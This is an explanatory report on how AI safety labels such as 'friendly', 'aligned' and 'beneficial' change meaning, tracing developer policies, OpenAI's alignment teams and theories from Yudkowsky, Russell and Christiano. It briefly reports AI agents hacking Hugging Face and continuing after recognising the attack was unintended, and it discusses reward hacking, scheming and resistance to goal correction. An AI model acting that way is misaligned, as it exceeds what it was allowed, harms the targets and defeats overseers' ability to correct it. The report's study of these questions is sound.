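# How AI developers' names for their safety philosophies change in meaning

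## Names, promises and the ways their meaning changes

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that oversee them, tend to sum up their approach to safety in a single adjective. Over the past quarter-century, they and the researchers around them have promised friendly, beneficial, responsible, trustworthy and, most recently, humanist AI. In this report, a label of this kind is a safety name. A safety name usually comes with a commitment, meaning a statement of who will do what, under which condition, by what standard, and what follows if they do not. Names often last longer than commitments. A company can keep a name that the public knows and approves of while it rewrites the promises attached to it.

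Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. In version 3.0, issued in February 2026, Anthropic kept the title but dropped its earlier promise to pause even if its competitors did not. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compares successive versions of such policies, counts 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0, none of which are reflected in the policy's name.

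### The documents and who can change them

Four developers recur in the history of these names: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, with its research laboratory Google DeepMind; Microsoft; and Anthropic. Governments matter too, especially European Union institutions, which have made "trustworthy AI" a policy term. The names appear in documents that differ greatly in authority.

| Document | What it usually holds | Who can change it |
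|---|---|---|
| Research paper | A new term and an argument for it | The authors can correct or withdraw the paper, but nobody controls how others go on to use the term |
| Company charter | A short public statement of purpose | The company's leaders |
| Principles | A list of values such as fairness or privacy | The company or public body that issued them |
| Frontier safety framework | Tests for severe risks, and the safeguards that follow from the results | The developer, which in some places must then inform a regulator or the public |
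| Tax filing | For an American nonprofit, a yearly public description of its mission | The nonprofit, which writes the description afresh each year |
| Law | Duties backed by legal penalties | A legislature, though courts and regulators can alter how a clause applies without touching its text |

A charter in this sense is not a certificate of incorporation, which legally creates a company and which directors can amend only through a formal legal procedure.

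Frontier safety frameworks contain the most detailed promises. Each is a developer's published policy for judging and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger duties once a model reaches them. Twelve developers have published one since a summit on AI in Seoul in 2024. Their titles differ; OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Developers decide what a revised framework promises, but some must disclose the changes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that have signed up must send each update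 to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog.

### Five parts of a commitment and four ways to change it

Suppose a company publishes this sentence under the name "careful AI": "We will have outside experts test every new model before we release it, release it only if it refuses at least 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and withdraw any model released without passing this test."

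The actor is the company, and the action it promises is to arrange outside testing and hold back any model that fails. The condition is that a new model is about to be released. The standard is 99 refusals in 100, and the consequence of breaking the promise is withdrawal.

Zhu, who had to code 710 individual commitments, used a finer division. *Silent Revision* counts a change as material if it alters the scope of a commitment, its threshold or trigger, the actor, the strength of the obligation, the scope of disclosure or the consequence. Strength of obligation is the difference between "must" and "may". The five-part scheme treats it as part of the action, since a company that "may" test its models has promised nothing about testing. Zhu uses "consequence" to mean whatever a test result obliges the developer to do next, whereas in the five-part scheme it means what happens when the developer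 breaks a commitment.

One question sorts changes to the invented sentence: what conduct would have broken the promise before, and what would break it now?

A name narrows when it comes to cover fewer harms, systems or duties. The company might replace "any new model" with "any new model larger than its predecessor". Releasing an untested model of the same size or smaller would then no longer break the promise. The rest of the wording, including the figure of 99 in 100, would stay the same, so the promise would look as strict as before.

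When a name broadens, it covers more things, and the company promises each of them less precisely. The new text might read: "We will have outside experts assess every new model for danger, fairness, privacy, energy use and effects on jobs, and release it only when its performance is appropriate." Under the old text, the company could not release a model that refused 90 of 100 dangerous requests. Now it can, if it considers 90 appropriate. But the old text also allowed the company to release a model without any privacy assessment, which the new text forbids, so a comparison has to check both what has become allowed and what has become forbidden. Zhu always counts a commitment that has become both stronger and weaker as weakened. This keeps the counting consistent but hides what a reader may have gained.

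Emptying happens when a company keeps using the name but no longer attaches to it any promise the company could break. An example would be a policy that said only, "Careful AI guides everything we do, and we may draw on outside expertise where appropriate." The company could skip every test, keep selling the model and still accurately say that it was following its policy.

In a replacement, a company adopts a new name and drops some of the commitments it made under the old one. If it kept them all, it would only be renaming its policy. Suppose the company replaces "careful AI" with "confident AI", and the new policy keeps the outside testing and the 99 in 100 requirement but omits withdrawal. Releasing an untested model would break either policy, but leaving that model on the market would break only the old one. Readers would need to know that the new policy replaced the old one to notice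 this change.

Wording and meaning can change separately. If the company rewrites its promise as "complies with at most 1 of every 100 dangerous requests", its duty stays the same, provided a model can only comply or refuse. Among real frameworks, Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a framework file with different text at the same web address or under the same version label. Only two involved a material change. But small words can matter. Following the conventions of legal drafting, Zhu treats a list that begins with "including" as part of the promise, so dropping an item is a material change. A list that begins with "for example" only illustrates a rule that stands without it.

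A promise can also change in meaning while its wording stays the same. The invented company could start hiring its "outside experts" from a firm it owns, or shorten a separate list of what counts as a dangerous request. Either change would make the promise less binding. If the promise refers to a standard like "industry best practice", it can weaken without the company doing anything, because that standard drops whenever competitors become less careful.

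None of this settles whether a change was wrong. If the refusal test turns out to count evasive answers as refusals, for example, the company ought to replace it. Such a correction is easier to believe if the developer names the evidence behind it and makes the change before the old promise has begun to cost money. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer has adapted a promise or weakened it. Zhu cites Stelling and colleagues, who assessed twelve frameworks and observed that nobody outside the company can tell the difference without a changelog.

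### Why the words are vague

Four older theories, none of them about AI, help to explain why safety names bend so easily.

The philosopher Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, compared two disputes about a painting. People who disagree over whether it is painted in oils agree on what "painted in oils" means, so they could settle the matter by inspecting it. People who disagree over whether it is a work of art also disagree on how the term should be used. A dispute over whether an AI model "refuses 99 of every 100 dangerous requests" is like the first, while a dispute over whether its developer's approach is "responsible" is much closer to the second.

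Gallie set several conditions for an essentially contested concept. The word must praise an achievement with several parts, which people can rank in different orders without absurdity. Changing circumstances must be able to alter what counts as the achievement in ways nobody can predict. Each side must also know that others contest its use of the word, and must use the word against them. Gallie illustrates this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges. One team bowls for speed, others for direction or swerve, and each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they sincerely think it plays the game best.

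The condition about changing circumstances bears most directly on promises. Gallie infers from it that a person's proper use of such a word today is no sure guide to their equally proper use of it tomorrow. A developer could fairly claim that latitude for the word "responsible", but not for a commitment, which is worthless unless others can use it to predict what the developer will do next.

Safety names may not be essentially contested concepts. Gallie considered the objection that people in such disputes are using one word for two different concepts. He answered that in a genuine contest, all sides look back to a shared exemplar, a team or tradition whose way of playing they all accept as the way to play. It is hard to say what the exemplar of responsible AI would be. If there is none, some disputes over the term are confusions that a definition would end.

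The American philosopher Charles Stevenson offered a less charitable account in "Persuasive Definitions" (*Mind*, 1938), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. Many familiar words both describe something and convey approval of it. A persuasive definition changes the description but keeps the approval, in order to redirect people's attitudes. In Stevenson's example, one speaker says that a mutual friend lacks culture because the friend has had little education and makes few literary references. The other replies that the friend is imaginative and original, and therefore a person of deeper culture than most. The second speaker still uses "culture" as praise but has changed its meaning to fit the friend. A developer that redefines "safe" to fit the model it is about to sell would be doing much the same.

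The French research laboratory ICAR, in *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, objects that Stevenson treats only the second speaker as a persuader. The first speaker also uses the traditional definition for a purpose, to keep the friend from being counted as cultured. The objection partly applies to safety names, since someone also chose a name's original meaning, and critics who insist on that meaning also want to influence attitudes. However, the developer made a promise in those words, which gives the original meaning a claim to be upheld that an earlier definition of culture lacks.

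Stevenson's account concerns speakers who want to change minds. In 1984 Eric Eisenberg, a scholar of communication, argued that organisations often prefer not to be clear because their members have several goals at once, some of them in conflict. Strategic ambiguity, as Eisenberg calls it, lets people with different views accept the same phrase. It makes organisational change easier, and it also preserves privileged positions. It can be used defensively too, and Evans (2009), reviewing Eisenberg's collected essays, gives the example of "plausible denial" in Oliver North's testimony to the US Congress in the 1980s. Similarly, a developer that has promised only to be careful can later plausibly deny that it promised outside tests.

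A promise can fail even when its wording is precise. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources, and improves the organisation's chances of survival. The organisation then decouples the structures from its daily work. The invented company could keep its sentence about careful AI word for word and test nothing. Comparing two versions of the text would not reveal this, so a reader would need evidence of what the company did.

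### Ethics washing, and a defence of vague words

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company uses ethical language, principles or committees to win a good reputation or put off regulation without changing its conduct to match. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", the same accusation about environmental claims. Ethics washing is harder to prove than emptying because it requires evidence of what the company did, and usually of why, whereas anyone can show that a promise is empty by reading it. Part of the worry is about who chooses what ethical terms mean. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers from two leading conferences on AI ethics and concluded that trustworthiness is a contested concept, shaped by those with the power to define it.

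Some writers defend vague words. Evans reports Eisenberg's view that organisations with different outlooks can act together "in the explicit absence of agreement". *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, applies a similar idea to AI. It treats "trust" as a boundary object, something that several groups can use together while interpreting it differently, and traces the lack of an agreed definition of trustworthy AI to four different worldviews. On this view, a stricter definition might drive some of the groups away. *Ambiguity in Organization Theory*, a survey by Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara (2023), acknowledges that ambiguity can both cause major problems in organisations and mobilise people for common causes.

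The same phrase can serve either purpose. *Shaping Strategic Action Through the Rhetorical Construction and Exploitation of Ambiguity*, a case study of a business school trying to become more international, found that people appealed to common values both to invite others to join in and to protect particular interests. Evans notes that Eisenberg's critics accused him of neglecting power, which seems fair here. The defence of ambiguity works best at the start of a negotiation, when rivals who could never agree on a test for fairness can at least agree to discuss fair AI. It offers little to someone who wants to know three years later whether a developer kept its word.

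### How far the names overlap

Reviews of the research literature suggest that safety names overlap too much in meaning for a reader to tell from the name what kind of promise to expect. Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, searched four research databases for papers from 2020 and 2021 and kept 254 out of 10,313 results. Only five of the 254 explicitly set out what makes AI "responsible". Researchers often used the term interchangeably with "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI". Göllner and colleagues also call "human-centred AI" similar in content, but they had only one source for its definition, compared with eight for trustworthy AI and six for ethical AI.

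They then compared the terms used to define the four names, which researchers were using interchangeably. Eight terms, or 24% of the total, appeared in every set: explainability, safety, fairness, accountability, ethics, security, privacy and transparency. The search probably influenced these figures. It returned only papers that mentioned privacy together with ethics, trust or explanation, which made privacy more likely to be a shared term. It did not look for the word "responsible", which may partly explain why so few papers defined it.

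Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI*, searched more broadly, looking in titles and keywords for words such as "fair", "bias", "safety" and "security". They gathered 17,799 articles published since 2015 and treated them all as research on responsible AI, but only 380, about 2%, explicitly used that term. They also found no consensus on its definition.

Researchers who distinguish the names disagree about which includes which. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues, 2023) describes three arrangements in a selective overview. Some researchers treat responsibility as a precondition of trustworthy AI, some treat trust as one component of responsible AI, and some list both as principles of ethical AI. *Trustworthy AI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes "huge overlaps" among trustworthy, ethical, beneficial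 and responsible AI but does not measure them. It suggests that beneficial and responsible AI also place demands on the people who use and govern the technology, while trustworthy AI mostly concerns the technology itself.

Reviews of published ethical guidelines find some convergence, but not on a single list. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) tabulates several of these reviews. Floridi and colleagues reduced 47 principles in six documents to five, and Fjeld and colleagues reduced 47 principles in 36 documents to eight. No principle has the same name on both lists, although "explicability" on one and "explainability" on the other are clearly similar in meaning.

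*Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024) provides the best evidence that the confusion is limited. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had suggested that policymakers and researchers might be using the same key terms with different meanings. Toney-Wails and colleagues compared 322,209 research papers with ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The papers and policy documents emphasised different terms. "Accountability", for example, was among the most frequent terms in the policy documents but the least used in the research. But where both used a term, the definitions differed only modestly.

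Governments can agree on a definition without committing to act on it. All five stressed accountability, but three did not say who would be accountable when a government agency uses AI. Only Canada and the United Kingdom set out a process for deciding this.

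## From friendly AI to alignment

"Friendly AI" is the oldest of the safety names, and it originally had a specific meaning. The person who coined it wrote more than 270 pages of requirements for a kind of machine that nobody knew how to build.

### What a Friendly AI had to do

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name "Friendly AI" at the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied it to AI systems that benefit people and do not harm them, ranging from systems just able to make real-world plans to systems far beyond human ability. The name described behaviour, and Yudkowsky warned that it did not mean copying the human instinct for friendship. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction for general readers, described such an AI more simply as one that does things that are, on the whole, good for humanity.

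The requirements were strict because Yudkowsky expected the system to rewrite itself. A safeguard that worked only while the AI was fairly stupid, or while it believed something false, was not enough, because it would fail as the AI improved. Designers also could not assume they could restrain the AI by force. Its goals had to stay good through every round of self-modification and remain open to correction, because the programmers might have got them wrong.

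These demands are in tension. An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change that goal. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI treat the programmers' statements as evidence about the goal, not as the goal itself. In one example, a programmer means to tell the AI that it has been Friendly, types "Fierndly" and then corrects the typo. The AI can learn from this that the programmer intended to say something and the words failed to express it. It could then extend the lesson and accept that the programmers had reasoned badly, or had designed its whole goal system badly.

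Yudkowsky also explained what "good" meant. He held that a Friendly AI should base its morality on what human minds have in common and leave out its programmers' personal beliefs. He argued that overlaying everyone's preferences would mostly cancel out selfishness, because each person's selfishness favours a different person, while altruism would add up. This is more an analogy than a derivation, and a prejudice that most people share would presumably add up too.

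The standard of success allowed some disagreement. The AI's idea of good had to converge at least as far as human intuitions do, and Yudkowsky guessed that at least 95% of people would call it unFriendly to exterminate humanity to solve a mathematical problem. The AI had to be no more likely to go wrong than a human mind uploaded to a computer and enhanced. Any one person's possible gain or loss from the remaining disagreements had to be tiny compared with what everyone gained.

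From the start, "friendly" required less of a company than of a nonprofit, though Yudkowsky stated the difference openly. He wrote that the Singularity Institute, as a nonprofit, would build in more safeguards than an AI of a given level needed. A company that seriously expected its system to surpass humans should, in his view, add each structural safeguard one stage before it became necessary and teach the tenth of the moral content that gave 90% of the benefit. He observed that a business would not want its data-mining software arguing with the chief executive about layoffs.

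### Coherent extrapolated volition

Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) split the problem into three tasks. Yudkowsky considered keeping a goal stable while an AI rewrote itself relatively straightforward in theory, and choosing something good for the AI to do harder. The "hard part" was designing a framework for goals that would not wipe out humanity by default. He imagined an AI whose goal is a reward button, which people press when the AI pleases them. It ends up filling the solar system with representations of reward. Another AI, trained to make people smile, fills it with tiny smiley faces.

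Most of the essay nevertheless concerns what to want, which Yudkowsky warned was the most fun part to argue about. It starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is inside. Giving him box A respects his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to everyone. It is what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had developed further together. The AI should act on these wishes only where they agree.

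Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much the person's wishes contradict each other, as with someone who would be annoyed to get a banana and equally annoyed not to get one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. As any of these increases, the AI's licence to steer people towards something should weaken much faster than its licence to warn them off something. In his proposal, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a faint, confused one held by 60%, so agreement is not a majority vote. When the wishes are too chaotic to read, a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

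Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a starting point. The system would work out what humanity wanted instead of CEV and, if necessary, replace itself. He also treated the details as provisional, and admitted that the essay had gone out of date within two days.

### Users and critics of the name

The name spread more widely than the design. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, and Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, both praised *Creating Friendly AI*. According to Wikipedia's entry *Friendly artificial intelligence*, by January 2013 the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, described the idea. The entry defined friendly AI as AI that would have a positive rather than negative effect on humanity, which omits almost every requirement above.

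Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected in 2003 that the institute had neglected politics, since someone would have to make developers build safe systems. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued in 2006 that nobody could prove a sufficiently powerful AI would stay friendly. Despite the earlier praise, Goertzel wrote in 2010 that the institute had never properly argued for its claim that an AI without proven friendliness would almost certainly end humanity. Goertzel thought people would learn more by experimenting with early systems.

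Yudkowsky had already answered some other objections in 2004. If someone thinks it fair that he alone should own the world, his complaint does not count against CEV, because nobody else has a reason to accept a rule with his name in it. If one moral code really ought to govern the AI, and it would persuade anyone who listened with an open mind, extrapolation would arrive at it anyway. If machines cannot predict human moral judgement at all, the attempt would fail early, visibly and harmlessly. This last answer assumes a lot, because a system that models people slightly wrongly may not notice that it is failing. None of these replies answers Hibbard's objection about enforcement.

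### Four meanings of "aligned"

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and "alignment" began to displace "friendly" soon afterwards. Russell helped to popularise the new word. In a comment on the website Edge in November 2014, he argued that the field should stop pursuing pure intelligence and build intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He called this the value alignment problem. (Russell's later phrase for the aim was "provably beneficial" AI.)

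*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, expressed the idea mathematically as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a, b; θ). Here s is the state of the world, a and b are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ represents the person's preferences. Both players try to maximise the total expected reward, but only the person knows θ. The person's behaviour gives the robot evidence about θ, so the robot has a reason to watch and learn before committing to a course of action.

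MIRI's agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Under this new name, Soares and Fallenstein kept the older technical concerns, such as how an ideal reasoner should make decisions and when it could trust an improved successor. They also wanted systems that accept correction. But they left out CEV's answer to whose wishes should guide the system, and listed learning human values as an open problem.

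Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, narrowed the word further in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), calling an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An AI that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it bought them because it believed the person wanted apples. Christiano counted the mistake as a failure of competence. This definition, usually called intent alignment, does not depend on whether the operator's wishes are good for anyone else.

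Anthropic's Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted a form of alignment they could measure in a chatbot. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, they called an assistant aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant does what the user asks, asks for missing details and suggests a better approach when a request is ill-informed. Honesty includes not sounding more certain than the evidence allows. A harmless assistant avoids insults and discrimination, refuses to help with dangerous acts and takes care when giving sensitive advice. Askell and colleagues tested models on about 200 pairs of answers and acknowledged that people would judge these qualities differently.

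| Definition | Target | Whose values count | How one judges success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI, 2001 | Actions that help people and do not harm them, however capable the AI becomes | Everyone's, through what human minds share | The AI's morality is at least as dependable as an enhanced human's |
| CEV, 2004 | What humankind would want after more knowledge and reflection | Everyone's, weighted by strength and clarity | People would not go on to wish the programmers had chosen differently |
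| Value alignment, 2014–16 | The person's real preferences, which the AI must learn | Those of the people the AI serves | The person's own reward |
| MIRI's agenda, 2014 | Beneficial goals, reliably pursued | "Human interests", left open | A theory that justifies confidence before anyone runs the system |
| Intent alignment, 2018 | Trying to do what the operator wants | The operator's | The AI's motive, whatever the result |
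| Helpful, honest, harmless, 2021 | Good conduct as an assistant | The user's, limited by harm to others | People's comparisons of answers, and test questions |

### One request under each definition

Late one night, after a quarrel with her manager, a woman tells an AI system with access to her email to send her resignation immediately. She will bitterly regret it within a week, as the system has good reason to expect.

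The 2001 account of Friendly AI gives no clear instruction on whether to send the letter. In one short summary, Yudkowsky described Friendliness as the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". Sending the letter might help her do something stupid, but refusing might be coercion.

The reasoning behind CEV is firmer. If the woman would change her mind after a night's sleep, her volition is to keep the job, just as Fred's was to have box B. The extrapolation is short, since she would readily agree once calm, and predictable regret is a reason for the AI to say "wait". Yudkowsky thought a human friend should give way if she heard the argument and still disagreed, because people are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. But he did not extend this to a superhuman AI, which would share responsibility for a disastrous wish even if it had explained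 the danger. CEV might not deal with her email, because Yudkowsky thought it should settle a few background rules for the world and not manage individual lives.

Under Russell's approach, her request is only weak evidence of what she prefers, because she is angry. The system should probably ask her to confirm in the morning, since asking is a small inconvenience and a resignation is hard to undo. MIRI's agenda implies only that the system must let her stop or correct it.

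Christiano's definition depends on what "wants" means. If the system sends the letter because it believes she wants to leave, it is aligned but mistaken. If it expects her to regret it and sends the letter anyway because it earns credit for completed tasks, it is misaligned. If it holds the letter back because it believes she really wants to keep the job, it could also count as aligned, although she would be furious.

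If a user asked it to send her resignation letter, a helpful, honest and harmless assistant would probably point out the likely consequences, offer to save a draft, and send the letter if she insisted. Resigning is not the kind of dangerous act that Askell and colleagues wanted an assistant to refuse to help with. However, a rater comparing two replies sees only the conversation, so the score would not reflect any regret she felt a week later.

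Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, raises a problem with using that regret as the test. Unless people specify the relevant intention beforehand, they can call almost any bad outcome "unintended" afterwards, and "misaligned" comes to mean whatever went wrong. Großmann compares this to negligence law, which judges an action by what the person could have known when they acted. In the example, the system could foresee the regret. If she had regretted leaving only because her employer unexpectedly doubled everyone's pay, the same email would not have been evidence of misalignment.

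### What safety researchers work on

Research that grew out of MIRI's agenda has become a very small part of published AI safety research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading AI, language-processing and AI ethics conferences. Agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal agent should reason, decide and hold goals, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Over the same period, papers on attacks and defences, "capability control" and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. Interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, fell from 55.9% to 32.5%.

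Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, but the number of papers hardly changed. Silva found only 34 safety papers in 2020, about six of them on agent foundations, and 1,282 in 2025, about eight of them on agent foundations. Over the same period, the work around it grew from about six papers to about 770. The 2020 share is also sensitive to how papers are classified, since moving one paper to another category would change it by about three percentage points. Silva marks the shares for years with fewer than 50 papers as unstable.

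"Capability control" is also a misleading label here, because all 398 papers in that group are about alignment training, which means training models to behave as people want. The group's full name includes unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge, but none of the papers are about it. The growth therefore came largely from the kind of work Askell and colleagues had described, together with attempts to break models and to protect them.

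Silva used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract. The model first screened papers for a safety or ethics focus, then recorded each remaining paper's subject and how central the safety or ethics concern was. A second model repeated the work on a sample and put 85% of the papers in the same broad subject group. The judgments about whether safety was central enough for a paper to count were less reliable, since much of the agreement on them could have been due to chance. The study also omits workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, which matters a good deal for agent foundations because MIRI published much of its work outside the main conferences.

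The definition of safety also affects the totals. Silva chose a narrow one, centred on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, included more work on robustness and on explaining how models reach decisions. Silva's collection included 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. Silva's first screening put only 27% of them in that category.

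Roytburg and Miller also found a split over the word "alignment". Safety researchers tend to treat alignment as a problem of control, whereas ethics researchers ask whose values and interests an AI system's objective represents. The two groups seldom work together. In the network of researchers they studied, 83% of collaborations stayed within one group.

Many papers do not make clear what they mean by alignment. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on making AI behave in socially desirable ways, drawn from a large archive of language-processing research and covering 2022 to August 2025. Annotators read each title and abstract and recorded what the authors wanted the system to do. Their most frequent label was "underspecified". Some of those papers may define their target later, but readers would expect the abstract to state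 what the authors are aligning a model to.

Within this collection, 75 papers treated alignment as optimising several objectives, with helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as typical examples. Researchers usually used people's ratings of answers to represent human values, and seldom explained why those ratings were the right guide. Askell and colleagues had offered their three words as a rough description of a good assistant, but these later papers treated them as quantities to increase.

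MIRI still uses "alignment" for the original problem. Großmann quotes its 2026 position that AI development should stop altogether until somebody has solved alignment. A researcher who calls a chatbot "well aligned" may therefore not be disagreeing with a MIRI researcher who says that alignment is unsolved.

### Alignment as a team name at OpenAI

OpenAI announced a Superalignment team in July 2023, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company asked how people could ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. This question applied Christiano's goal to the kind of system Yudkowsky had worried about. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years, partly by building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had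 secured by then to the effort.

The pledge was unusually concrete, but it applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. As OpenAI added data centres, the pledged amount could become a smaller share of the company's total without breaking the promise. OpenAI set no minimum for any single year, named nobody to check the figure and stated no consequence for missing it.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Bloomberg reported that week that OpenAI had dissolved the team and was spreading its work across other research groups. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI technically had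 until 2027 to deliver, but with the team gone, outsiders had even less chance of finding out whether it did.

OpenAI used the word again that September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team was meant to promote the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In this name, "alignment" referred to aligning the company, and no longer to the goals of an AI system.

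Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded this team too, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) gives the same account but relies on Platformer's reporting. Achiam left the company in July, according to *OpenAI权力洗牌* (徐, 2026), a Chinese news report based on posts on X.

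The end of a team is weaker evidence than it seems, because its work can continue under another name. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice-president in July 2026. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. Constantin (2026) records OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the team still exists. Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute, but they could have checked a published figure for computing power.

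### A workable target, or a missing hard part

The charitable reading of this history is that researchers narrowed their goal to something they could work on. Friendly AI gave them very little to test. In 2004 nobody could compute what humankind would want after more reflection, or show that a design had got it wrong, whereas anyone can now check whether a chatbot lies. The narrower definitions also catch serious failures without requiring a theory of what humanity wants. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, the evaluation organisation METR called it a "misalignment incident", as Großmann recounts. The agents had recognised that nobody had intended the attack but carried on, and one of them noted that its peers were doing the same.

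On the harsher reading, researchers dropped the hard part and kept the prestige of working on it. Yudkowsky's example of an AI whose reward button is pressed whenever it pleases people is uncomfortably close to a model trained on people's ratings. Großmann cites experiments in which Gao and colleagues trained models to score well on a learned stand-in for human judgement. Further training at first improved the answers by a more trusted measure, then made them worse.

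However, those same experiments show that researchers do study the reward-button problem. They usually call it reward hacking, and much of their work on it would not count as agent foundations. Other problems get less coverage. In six years of conference papers, Silva found 14 mainly about scheming and deception and two mainly about controlling a model that might be working against its users. A system that hides its aims could still give answers that raters find helpful, honest and harmless.

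The charitable reading seems right for the definitions of 2018 and 2021. Christiano said plainly that intent alignment was only one part of making AI go well, and Askell and colleagues called their assistant a "laboratory". The reading fits the later literature less well, because "aligned" often appears there without the original exclusions or any stated target. It fits OpenAI's record worst. The Superalignment team had resumed work on the hard part with a budget and a four-year plan, but OpenAI closed the team after ten months.

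## Beneficial AI and the wording of OpenAI's mission

The mission that OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had to promote depends on one word of approval, "benefits". AI researchers were already calling their goal "beneficial AI" before the company existed, and some of them defined "beneficial" precisely enough to use in calculations. OpenAI's founders adopted the word in December 2015. The company still uses it but has removed most of the clauses that used to accompany it.

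### Beneficial AI as a research goal

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". In the letter, this meant that AI systems must do what people want them to do. Thousands of people signed it, including many leading AI researchers.

A list of research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark accompanied the letter. It divided the work of making AI robust into four problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, and validity means making sure the specification was the right one. Security means keeping attackers out. Control means being able to correct a system after it has started running. The list also covered law and economics, including the effects of automation on jobs, so "beneficial" was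 a broader word than "safe" from the beginning.

Two years later the institute held a conference at Asilomar in California and published 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of the attendees supported. Under the first, research should aim at beneficial intelligence rather than undirected intelligence. Under others, teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and superintelligence should benefit all of humanity rather than one state or organisation. These are aims more than commitments. Most don't specify when they apply, how to judge compliance or what happens if they are broken. A company could endorse all 23 while still racing its rivals and holding them responsible for it.

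In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell defined "beneficial" more strictly, calling machines beneficial to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve people's objectives. As in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which it has to learn. "Provably beneficial" means that good behaviour follows mathematically from these assumptions, though such a proof guarantees good behaviour only if the assumptions are true.

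### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper by Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues, works through a small example. A robot is considering an action but does not know whether the person it works for would like the result. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, while switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a person who knows what they want will allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to let the person control the off switch, even without a separate rule telling it to obey.

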